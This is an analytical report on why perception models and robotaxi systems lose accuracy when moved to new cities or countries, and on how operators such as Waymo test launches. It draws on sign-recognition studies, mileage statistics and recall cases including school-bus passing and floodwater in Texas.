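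The local scores are probably too high as well. The dataset has about 12 images per camera, so many training and test images probably show the same junctions. Annotators also started from boxes drawn by the same type of detector as the one that scored 0.838, which would favour that type.

Further training on a missing category is an obvious remedy. *Eyes on the Road* (2026), a study of where Indian motorcyclists look, fine-tuned a COCO-trained detector to recognise autorickshaws. The detector's precision was 92.7% and its recall 75.9%, so few detections were wrong but it missed about one object in four. To correct wrong labels, the researchers gave each tracked object its most frequent label and settled unclear cases by hand. A car in traffic can use only the first of these corrections.

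### Detectors that accept free text

A free-text detector, also called an open-vocabulary detector, replaces the fixed list with phrases that an engineer can change without retraining. The usual principle is the one behind CLIP, a model that learned from pairs of images and captions. One network turns an image x into a vector f(x), and another turns a phrase t into a vector g(t). The model then chooses the phrase whose vector points most nearly in the same direction as the image's:

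answer = the phrase t with the highest cos(f(x), g(t))

An engineer can add "autorickshaw" to the list of phrases in seconds, but someone has to know that it should be added, and the model must have learned what the word refers to. The model still compares each object only with the listed phrases, so an object that matches none of them can get a wrong label.

In the *BMD-45* study, Grounding DINO, a widely used free-text detector, scored 0.13 mAP on expert-labelled Bengaluru images without any training on them, roughly level with the weakest detectors trained on other datasets. The best detector trained on IDD scored 0.46, and one fine-tuned on about 2,700 of the expert-labelled images scored 0.70 on held-out images. The test images for these scores overlap only partly, and the high viewpoint affects every detector that hadn't trained on it, so the scores aren't an exact measure of how well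 a free-text detector would work from a car.

Results from street-level images are more favourable, at least for finding unusual objects. *On the Potential of Open-Vocabulary Models for Object Detection* (2024) tested detectors on such objects. Grounding DINO and OmDet, which both accept free text, outperformed YOLOv8, which has a fixed list of labels. YOLO-World, which also accepts free text, was much weaker on small objects. Grounding DINO did worse when the researchers combined several prompts than when they ran each one separately, which is a problem for a car because it needs to look for dozens of things at once in little time.

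*ROADWork* (2024) tested two free-text models on objects found at road works. An older detector fine-tuned on labelled road works scored 25.7 AP higher. On these results, free-text models would be a poor substitute for local labels. They seem most useful for finding examples of a new category for people to label, or as a second check alongside an ordinary detector.

### Signs and signals that follow another standard

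Road signs should be easier to transfer than vehicles because they follow published designs, but there are several standards. *Accelerating Road Sign Ground Truth Construction with Knowledge Graph and Machine Learning* (2020) names three main ones: the Vienna Convention, the American Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices, and a southern African standard. American states can adopt the federal manual or write their own version. According to *Virtual Windshields* (2014), the 1968 conference in Vienna tried to create one international system but recognised the European and American systems as equally good, and both remain in use.

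European signs mostly use shapes and symbols. A warning is usually a triangle with a red border, and a speed limit is a number in a red ring. The American equivalents are a yellow diamond and a white rectangle with the words "SPEED LIMIT" above the number. American signs generally use more text, so a model that recognises only symbols would miss instructions such as "NO TURN ON RED".

Traffic signs differ more between countries in appearance than in the rules they express. *TrafficSignBench* (2026), a test of whether driving systems obey signs, takes 34 signs from the Russian traffic code and checks whether other countries have an equivalent for each. Countries that signed the Vienna Convention had equivalents for 92% of the signs on average, leaving two or three without one. An equivalent can also be a combination of signs or a road marking, so a model that looks at one sign at a time might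 not recognise it.

Traffic lights also vary by country. Japan mostly uses horizontal lights with green on the left and red on the right, while horizontal lights in the United States have red on the left. Many Japanese green lights are also noticeably blue. A model that reads the colour correctly shouldn't have trouble with the different order. But in a night image where the lamp is so bright that it looks white, position may be the only clue, and a model trained on American lights would mistake red for green and green for red.

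A signal's meaning can change even within one country. In Ontario, a flashing green light means that oncoming traffic has a red light, so a driver can turn left across its path. In British Columbia, it means that pedestrians control the signal, and oncoming traffic may have a flashing green as well.

### Sign recognition across borders

Maletzky, Thumfart and Wruß (2021), in *Comparing the Machine Readability of Traffic Sign Pictograms in Austria and Germany*, isolated the effect of small design differences. They took photographs of signs on Austrian highways and replaced the pictograms with Austrian designs, German designs, or new designs proposed for Austria. They then blurred the images, reduced their resolution and added effects such as rain, applying the same changes to all three designs. The test covered 24 kinds of sign. Because the images differ only in the pictogram, the camera,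 weather and streets cannot explain any loss of accuracy.

| Trained on | Austrian signs | German signs | Proposed Austrian signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austrian signs | 98.9% | 83.9% | 80.2% |
| German signs | 82.0% | 98.9% | 77.4% |
| Proposed Austrian signs | not tested | 75.3% | 98.7% |

The transfer loss was about 15 points from Austria to Germany and 17 in the opposite direction. A model trained on current Austrian signs would lose even more on the proposed redesign of those signs, so transfer loss can also occur within one country.

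A few signs caused most of the errors. The German-trained model recognised only 1.1% of the Austrian signs for trucks with trailers, and often mistook them for the ordinary truck sign. Maletzky and colleagues examined which parts of the images influenced the models, and found that the models often relied on small details. For example, when identifying the Austrian warning about wrong-way drivers, the models ignored one of the three cars and almost all of the arrow. A classifier has to tell the listed signs apart, which it can do without using the features that give a sign its meaning.

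The 15 to 17 points are not an estimate for real cars, because manufacturers normally train on signs from many countries and the synthetic images were deliberately difficult. Germany also lacks four of the 24 signs, so the researchers had to assemble or borrow substitutes.

The Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset has the variety that the Austrian experiment lacked. In *The Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset for Detection and Classification*, Ertler, Mislej and colleagues (2019) drew boxes around 257,543 signs in street photographs from all over the world. Only 82,724 of the signs, or 32%, belong to one of the dataset's 313 classes. Another 85,122 were too small, blurred or hidden to identify. Fewer than half of the legible signs have a class. The others include direction signs, highway shields, and more than 45,000 signs that either matched none of the researchers' templates or matched one outside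 the 313 classes.

Their best model scored 83.4 mAP over the 313 classes. It could also label a sign "other sign", but the researchers excluded that category from the score. The score therefore measures how well the model handles signs on the list, but not how often it recognises that a sign isn't on it.

Pretraining on the worldwide data also raised the score for finding and naming signs on a Chinese dataset from 89.9 to 95.7. The model was trained on Chinese signs in both cases, so the gain doesn't show how well it would do in a country absent from its training data.

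Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, designed a stricter test with over a million images and 454 classes. For each national dataset, they removed all images of that region from the training data, then tested on that dataset. They report that CLIP did well in this setting. They also criticise an earlier cross-region benchmark for using only 46 classes shared by its source datasets, which leaves out many regional signs. Their larger list reduces that problem, but a sign that exists only in the removed region still has no training images.

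General models that answer questions about images might work out what an unfamiliar sign means from its text and symbols. In *SignReasoner* (2026), the best such model reached 68.0% on complex signs without special training, and a smaller version of it reached 54.1%. Newer models may do better, but 68.0% is far too low to rely on.

A catalogue may be more practical. *SignRAG* (Zhu, 2025) uses one model to describe a sign in words, searches a catalogue for similar signs, and has a second model choose among them. Zhu tested it with 303 regulatory signs from Ohio's manual. In principle, an engineer could adapt it to another country by replacing the catalogue, without new training images. The catalogue could also include each sign's local meaning, which an ordinary classifier doesn't provide.

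### Missed, unnamed or misunderstood

Three different failures can occur after a move, and each needs a different remedy.

The model may fail to detect an object. Suppose a person crosses a Hyderabad street at dusk and a model trained on Cityscapes labels those pixels as road. Adding labels wouldn't help, because the model's list already includes "person". The engineers need local training images, better sensors or both.

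The model may detect an object but have no correct label for it. For example, it may draw an accurate box around an autorickshaw and label it "car". The planner will probably avoid hitting the autorickshaw, but may predict that it will keep to a lane and turn like a car. To fix this, engineers need to add a new category and train the model on enough examples of it.

A model may label an object correctly in a place where the label means something different. A red ring with the number 50 is a speed limit in both Britain and France, but the British limit is in miles per hour. A car that kept its British rules would drive at 80 km/h in a French 50 km/h zone, even with perfect sign recognition. Engineers have to change the rule that connects the label to the car's behaviour, as they would for American rules about stopped school buses, because more images can't correct the error.

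An average over shared classes can reveal the first of these failures, because a missed person lowers the score for people, but it mostly hides the other two. For example, a detector could score 70 AP on cars, buses and trucks in a new city while having no category for the autorickshaws and animal-drawn carts that also use the roads there.

Average over the three shared classes: (70 + 70 + 70) / 3 = 70

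Average over all five local classes: (70 + 70 + 70 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 42

The missing categories may still affect the first figure. If the detector labels autorickshaws as cars, those detections count as false alarms and lower the score for cars. This looks like poor car detection, so an engineer might respond by collecting more pictures of cars. If the testers ignore all objects outside the shared list, these mistakes don't lower the score at all.

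The French speed limit has no effect on either average. The box and the label are both correct, so the model gets full marks.

Average scores can also hide failures on listed classes. In the Austrian sign test, a model that failed completely on one of the 24 signs and was perfect on the others would still score almost 96%.

A more useful test would start with everything on the local streets, including objects the model has no name for. Engineers could count how many of these objects the model draws a box around at all, and then how many of the boxes have the right label. They need to check the rules separately against the local traffic code, and can begin before the car has recorded any images there.

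## How robotaxi operators validate a new city

Robotaxi companies test their cars in a new city before carrying passengers there, but the tests are far too short to measure how often the cars will injure someone. Waymo, the American market leader, therefore relies heavily on its record in the cities it already serves. That is reasonable if the new city has few dangers that the older ones lack. But most of the best-documented faults that emerged after its recent launches were present throughout the fleet, and comparing a new city with an old one can't reveal a fault that both share.

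### From manual driving to public rides

Waymo's *Servus München* (2026) describes the first steps for Munich. Staff drive the cars manually across the city, and Waymo makes a high-definition map of the streets. The cars then drive themselves with a trained specialist at the wheel. Such maps typically record lanes, kerbs, signs and traffic lights in fine detail, so the perception model doesn't have to work out the permanent road layout from scratch. The planners that memorised their training streets also had prior knowledge of the road layout, although their developers hadn't intended it.

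Waymo next compares its cars' performance in the new city with a "proven baseline" and looks for unusual local characteristics, according to *Safe, Routine, Ready*, its November 2025 announcement of driverless operation in Miami and four other cities. Where necessary, engineers refine the software and test the changes on the road and in simulation. The company says it finds fewer of these local differences with every city, but it gives no figures. A list of the differences in each city would be some of the best evidence available on how well a driving system transfers.

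A result worse than the baseline may only mean that the new city's streets are harder. Perception research has the same weakness when it measures how much a model's performance drops outside its home city.

Next, the cars drive with nobody at the wheel, usually with Waymo's employees as the first passengers. In Miami, public rides began in January 2026, about two months after driverless operation started. They initially covered 60 square miles, according to The Independent's *Waymo announces ambitious timeline for London launch of its driverless taxis*.

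### Twelve criteria and a safety board

*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) explains how Waymo decided whether it was ready to expand its operational design domain (ODD) or release new software. The company set performance criteria in advance, estimated whether the system would meet each one, and then used judgement to combine the results. If the system wasn't ready, Waymo delayed the expansion or release.

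A 2025 paper expanded this into twelve acceptance criteria. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, which introduces the paper, says that they apply equally to new areas, new vehicles and software updates that affect safety. The aim is "absence of unreasonable risk", which means that the risk left after all precautions is acceptably low. The criteria are meant to establish that

- the system meets its stated requirements
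- it performs well for the intended use and in the intended places
- Waymo has reduced the known risks
- monitoring will catch new ones.

Robotaxi operators combine numerical measures with qualitative ones, and Waymo says no single measure is enough. For example, a low predicted crash rate would not justify a launch if nobody could monitor the cars properly afterwards.

Waymo's Safety Framework Steering Committee and Safety Board have a role in the decision and check the remaining risk against targets set beforehand. Waymo's announcement doesn't give the target values, so readers can't tell from it how strict the targets are or by how much a city passed.

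Outsiders have examined robotaxis' safety results more than operators' decisions to launch. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) mentions analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI that support Waymo's claim that its cars are safer than human drivers. Two federal bodies investigate particular failures: the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety and oversees recalls, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and makes recommendations.

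### What clean miles can show

Suppose that injury crashes happen at random, at an average rate of λ per mile. The chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record of that length would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20) / n ≈ 3 / n

A company with 100,000 clean miles in a new city can therefore say only that its rate is probably below 30 per million miles. The table gives the bound for other distances.

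| Miles without an event | 95% upper bound, events per million miles |
|---|---|
| 50,000 | 60 |
| 100,000 | 30 |
| 1 million | 3 |
| 3 million | 1 |
| 9 million | 0.33 |

The first row is the minimum test distance that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) requires before a company can apply for its first deployment permit. The last row is close to the total distance that all California permit holders drove in tests in the year to November 2025, which the California State Assembly puts at just over 9 million miles.

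For comparison, American police record very roughly 1.7 million injury crashes a year over about 3.2 trillion miles of driving. Most crashes involve more than one vehicle, so a typical vehicle is in an injury crash about once every million miles. The human rate is higher on city streets, perhaps several times the national average, and police don't hear about every crash. But even a human benchmark of 3 injury crashes per million miles is a tenth of the upper bound from 100,000 miles without an injury crash.

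A company would need to drive 3 million miles without an injury crash to show with 95% confidence that its injury crash rate is below 1 per million miles. If one such crash occurred, it would need about 4.7 million miles. A hundred test cars that each drove 100 miles a day would take 300 days to cover the 3 million. Deaths are much rarer, at about 1.2 per 100 million miles of American driving, so the company would need around 250 million miles without a death to show with the same confidence that its rate is below that.

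Operators can learn more from frequent, less serious events, such as hard braking or a specialist taking the wheel. If specialists take over once every 5,000 miles, a test of 100,000 miles contains about 20 takeovers, enough to distinguish the city from one where they happen several times as often. The operator has to assume that takeovers predict injuries as well in the new city as in its existing ones. The count also excludes hazards that never arose while a specialist was in the car.

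### Carrying evidence over from other cities

Since local driving is too short, the case for a launch has to include evidence from elsewhere. If λ is the rate of some dangerous event in the older cities, the rate in the new one is

λ(new) = k × λ(old)

The argument holds only if k is close to 1, at least after engineers have dealt with the local differences they found. This assumes that dangerous situations are about as common in the new city and that the cars handle them about as well.

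Local tests are a weak check on this assumption. Suppose an event happens once per million miles elsewhere but is ten times as common in the new city. In 100,000 local miles, the company should expect one event, but has a 37% chance of seeing none. Ruling out a tenfold increase takes 300,000 miles without an event. Ruling out a doubling takes 1.5 million, and even if the event were no more common in the new city than elsewhere, the company would have only a 22% chance of driving that far without one.

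A test can also miss seasonal hazards. Cars tested during the summer holidays meet few school buses, and those tested in a dry spring may never meet a flooded road.

Evidence can also become outdated when the car or its software changes. In August 2026, the California Public Utilities Commission (2026) approved in a single letter both passenger service in additional parts of California and the use of Waymo's new Ojai vehicle. For the Ojai in those areas, the record of the older Jaguars has to apply to a new place, vehicle and set of sensors at once. A software release can introduce a fault that millions of earlier miles could not have revealed.

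### School buses in Austin and Atlanta

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that displays its stop signals and stay stopped until the signals are off. According to NPR, the Austin school district documented 19 cases of Waymo cars passing its buses illegally. In one, a student had just crossed in front of the car and was still in the road. Atlanta's public schools reported six cases between May and 11 November 2025, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025).

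Waymo had only recently begun service in both cities. Education Week (2026) reported no documented cases in Los Angeles, which Waymo had served for longer. On this evidence alone, the cars seem to have encountered something in the South that their driving system hadn't learned to handle in California.

In its filing for NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traces the fault to a software release of 20 August 2025, which reached much of the fleet in mid-September. The cars already had a function to stop them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions, so a car that had stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on. This explanation does not involve location, and the recall covered all 3,067 driverless vehicles with the software, wherever they operated.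 More training images of school buses would not have fixed this fault, because the cars had detected the buses.

The release doesn't seem to explain every case. Atlanta's count begins in May, three months before the release, and Waymo dates the first known event from this fault to 22 September, so any earlier case must have had another cause. Waymo's engineers also found the fault while investigating an increased rate of such events, which suggests that some were already happening.

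Waymo finished updating the cars on 17 November 2025, but the violations continued. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus on the opposite side of an undivided road. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

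A human made the decisive mistake, but the system needed help to confirm signals that were in plain view on a clear, dry morning. The exchange also shows that remote staff, as well as the car, have to recognise local situations in a new city, in this case from more than a thousand miles away.

Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports another Austin case on 25 March. Safety researcher Koopman had already concluded in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall did not fully solve the problem. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, because most of the violations happened after Waymo had installed it. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo says it has improved the cars' behaviour and has received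 no citations since March.

If the software was the same everywhere, one possible reason the reports came from two cities is that their school districts were better at recording violations. The bus in the January case had cameras to film passing vehicles, and Austin's district reported thousands of violations in the school year, the vast majority by human drivers, according to School Bus Fleet. Five other vehicles passed the same bus in January. A district without such cameras would have documented fewer cases. Wide, undivided roads like the one in Austin could also make the situation more common or harder to interpret.

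To separate these explanations, Waymo would have to publish how many stopped school buses its cars met in each city and how many they passed illegally. A higher rate of illegal passes per stopped bus in Austin than in Los Angeles would be evidence of a local problem, but the number of cases alone is not.

A local test would probably have missed the fault. Waymo knows of 12 citations related to it between 25 September and 14 November 2025, when the fleet was driving about 2 million miles a week. At that rate, roughly 0.8 citations per million miles, a test of 100,000 miles has a 92% chance of producing none. Citations undercount the events, and the Austin rate was probably higher. But the fault appeared after both cities had opened, so no launch test could have caught it.

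### Floodwater in San Antonio

San Antonio was one of the five cities in Waymo's November 2025 announcement. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car that entered floodwater there in April 2026 was on a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on.

The recall covers all versions of the software since March 2022, long before Waymo carried passengers in San Antonio, so the car would presumably have done the same on a flooded road in Phoenix. But flash floods are a well-known danger in central Texas, and moving there made the situation more likely. In the terms used for perception models, this is closer to difficulty of the target than to transfer loss, because the weakness was already present in every city and the new one exposed it.

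Before the launch, Waymo's engineers could have listed the conditions that make local roads impassable and tested the cars' response to each on a closed course or in simulation. They would have needed local flood records more than local driving data. This method is better than a comparison with the older cities, which would have revealed the problem only if floods had already occurred there.

As an immediate remedy, Waymo reduced the ODD by changing its maps and weather controls to keep cars off faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. Transport Topics' *Waymo Issues Robotaxi Recall After San Antonio Flood Incident* reports that the company was still working on a final remedy in May. Until the cars react correctly to floods, the immediate remedy depends on predicting where floods will occur.

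### Closed freeways in Phoenix and San Francisco

Waymo's next recall, in June 2026, covered 3,871 vehicles and followed incidents in two of the cities where it has operated longest. Its cars drove into closed freeway construction zones at least 13 times, six in Phoenix and seven in San Francisco, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch*. Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) reports that the cars did not recognise signs announcing closed ramps and drove past them.

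A move to a new city can't have caused this, but the cars had entered a new part of their operational design domain (ODD), because Waymo had opened freeway rides to the public in these cities only in late 2025. Types of road can differ as much as cities do. In construction zones, the road also no longer matches the stored map, so the car depends on what it perceives at that moment.

In November 2026, California barred Waymo from the state's freeways after a series of such incidents, and the company then stopped driving on all US freeways. It filed a second recall over closed freeway lanes on 19 November and was still working on the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

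A separate recall on the same day concerned people directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions and then had its view of the officer briefly blocked. Waymo completed that update on 6 November. This fault could matter more abroad, because police gestures and equipment differ between countries.

### Why a fleet average says little about one city

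Waymo's crash record is the strongest evidence for its overall safety. Autotypos' *Τα πλήρως αυτόνομα ταξί τρακάρουν 16 φορές λιγότερο από τον κοινό οδηγό* reports that in August 2026, Waymo claimed one-sixteenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers and one-fourteenth as many crashes that injured pedestrians, over more than 217 million driverless miles. In December 2025, NPR reported reductions of 91% and 92% in these categories, which leave about one-eleventh and one-twelfth as many crashes, so the claimed advantage has grown as Waymo has expanded.

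These figures combine all cities, and those with the most miles dominate. Suppose 215 million of the 217 million miles came from established cities with a crash rate of 1, in some unit, and 2 million came from a new city with a rate of 10. The average would be

(215 × 1 + 2 × 10) / 217 ≈ 1.08

The new city would be ten times as dangerous, but the fleet's rate would rise by only 8%.

A separate crash rate for each city avoids this problem but takes time to become informative. If human drivers average one injury crash per million miles, they would still have none in 2 million miles 14% of the time. Having no injury crashes over that distance is therefore encouraging but not conclusive.

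Each city's robotaxi crash rate should also be compared with the rate for human drivers on the same streets. A robotaxi may crash more often in a new city because traffic there is denser, and human drivers face the same traffic. The human rate serves as a reference, like the local model in perception research, but a less exact one because it doesn't show how well Waymo's system would drive if engineers had developed it in that city. If the cars' advantage over local drivers shrank in each new city, the move would be a plausible cause, provided that road types and times of day were comparable.

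### What California and Britain require

In California, a company tests with a safety driver, then without one, and can then apply to deploy its cars. Fredly (2026), in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*, reports a minimum of 50,000 test miles in each testing phase for light vehicles. For the original deployment permit, the DMV requires the company to drive the required miles on public roads throughout the intended operational design domain (ODD). This can ensure that the company has experience in the area, but it can't show that its cars have a low injury rate.

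California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes stricter readiness criteria for permits and new standards for remote staff. The staff standards are relevant to cases like the one in Austin, where a remote assistant misidentified the bus's signals.

Waymo needed two approvals to expand to more of California. The DMV approved the larger operational design domain (ODD), and the California Public Utilities Commission then had to approve an updated passenger safety plan. Waymo submitted that plan on 28 January 2026 and received approval on 14 August. After the DMV's decision, Waymo had hoped to start carrying riders in San Diego in mid-2026, according to CBS News.

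Britain's Automated Vehicles Act requires self-driving vehicles to pass tests proving that they are at least as safe, competent and careful as human drivers, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Waymo gears up to launch robotaxis in London this year*. This standard doesn't set a minimum mileage, but test driving alone would still provide too few miles to show that a vehicle meets it, so an applicant would also need simulation, records of less serious incidents or results from other places.

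A permit route for driverless passenger services has existed since May 2026, but London's first robotaxi service didn't use it. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) explains that cars from the British developer Wayve and its partner Uber have private hire licences instead, so the law requires a human in each car. To use the driverless route, an operator also needs consent from the local licensing authority in each area where it offers a taxi-like service.

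### London, Tokyo, Munich and Singapore

Waymo is preparing services in four cities outside the United States. In January 2026, it had dozens of cars with safety drivers in London, mapping the streets and collecting data. Slashdot's *Waymo Is Expanding to Germany* (2026) reports that by August it had applied for a British licence. In Tokyo, it has tested in seven wards since 2025 with staff from the taxi company Nihon Kotsu in the cars, according to Dünya's *Tokyo’da takside direksiyon boş kalacak İlk 100 araç için takvim açıklandı*. The Singapore project is at the earliest stage of the four, with services due to start in 2028 (The Straits Times, *Waymo’s driverless ride-share cars to start offering services in Singapore in 2028*).

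| City | Side of the road | Latest reported stage | Planned public service |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | Left | Licence application (August 2026) | Late 2026 |
| Tokyo | Left | Tests with trained staff in the cars (September 2026) | 2027 |
| Munich | Right | Manual driving and mapping about to begin (August 2026) | Late 2027 |
| Singapore | Left | First cars due within months (September 2026) | 2028 |

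Traffic drives on the left in three of the four cities, which Waymo's American service has never done. The research on Boston and Singapore suggests that driving side is only part of the difficulty, and engineers can partly correct for it by mirroring existing data. Dünya reports that Waymo is also adapting its system to Tokyo's narrow streets and dense pedestrian traffic. The American record still provides some evidence of how the cars recognise a cyclist or brake for a child, but much less of how they turn across oncoming traffic when driving on the left.

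Waymo's timetables suggest that it considers Tokyo and Singapore harder to enter than another American city. Waymo will have tested in Tokyo for one to two years before its service opens there. In Singapore, specialists will drive manually throughout 2027 to map the streets, and Waymo will adapt the system to the country's road geometry and weather, according to Engadget's *Waymo is expanding to Singapore*. Permits and partners may account for some of this time, so the schedules are only weak evidence of technical difficulty.

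The Tokyo partners plan to start with a small fleet and expand gradually to 100 cars. The Business Times' *Waymo to start Tokyo robotaxi service next year in Asia push* reports that Japan still requires a human in the driver's seat and that Waymo needs further permits. Toyota announced on 30 October 2026 that it would launch driverless taxis in Japan with Waymo in 2027, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Toyota, Waymo to start driverless taxi operations in Japan* (2026).

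A small fleet limits the harm a hidden fault can do, but it gathers evidence slowly. If each car drives 100 miles a day, 100 cars take 100 days to cover a million miles, while ten cars take almost three years.

### Wayve, Baidu and Tesla

Wayve and Tesla both promote systems that don't need high-definition maps. This should make it faster to enter a new city, since nobody has to survey every street first. But the perception model then has to get the lane layout right on streets it has never seen. Mapping models lost more than half their score on this task when tested on new nuScenes streets. Those models were much smaller than a commercial system and trained on far less data, so their results don't predict how much a commercial system would lose. Baidu, the Chinese operator, has traditionally used detailed maps, as Waymo does.

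According to BNN Bloomberg's *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026), Wayve's service with Uber began in London in September 2026 with a human ready to intervene. London is Wayve's home city, so the service doesn't test how well its system transfers to a new one. Its supervised miles could still be useful evidence if the company published how often the human intervened and what would probably have happened without the intervention. Baidu, which plans to enter Britain through the ride-hailing company Lyft, would be moving its system to a new country.

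Tesla's supervised system is already used in many places, but the company's collision figures for Australia are weak evidence that it transfers well, because they reflect the driver and the system together. The collision rate could stay low in a new country even if drivers had to correct the system more often, so the number of corrections per mile would better indicate how well the system transferred.
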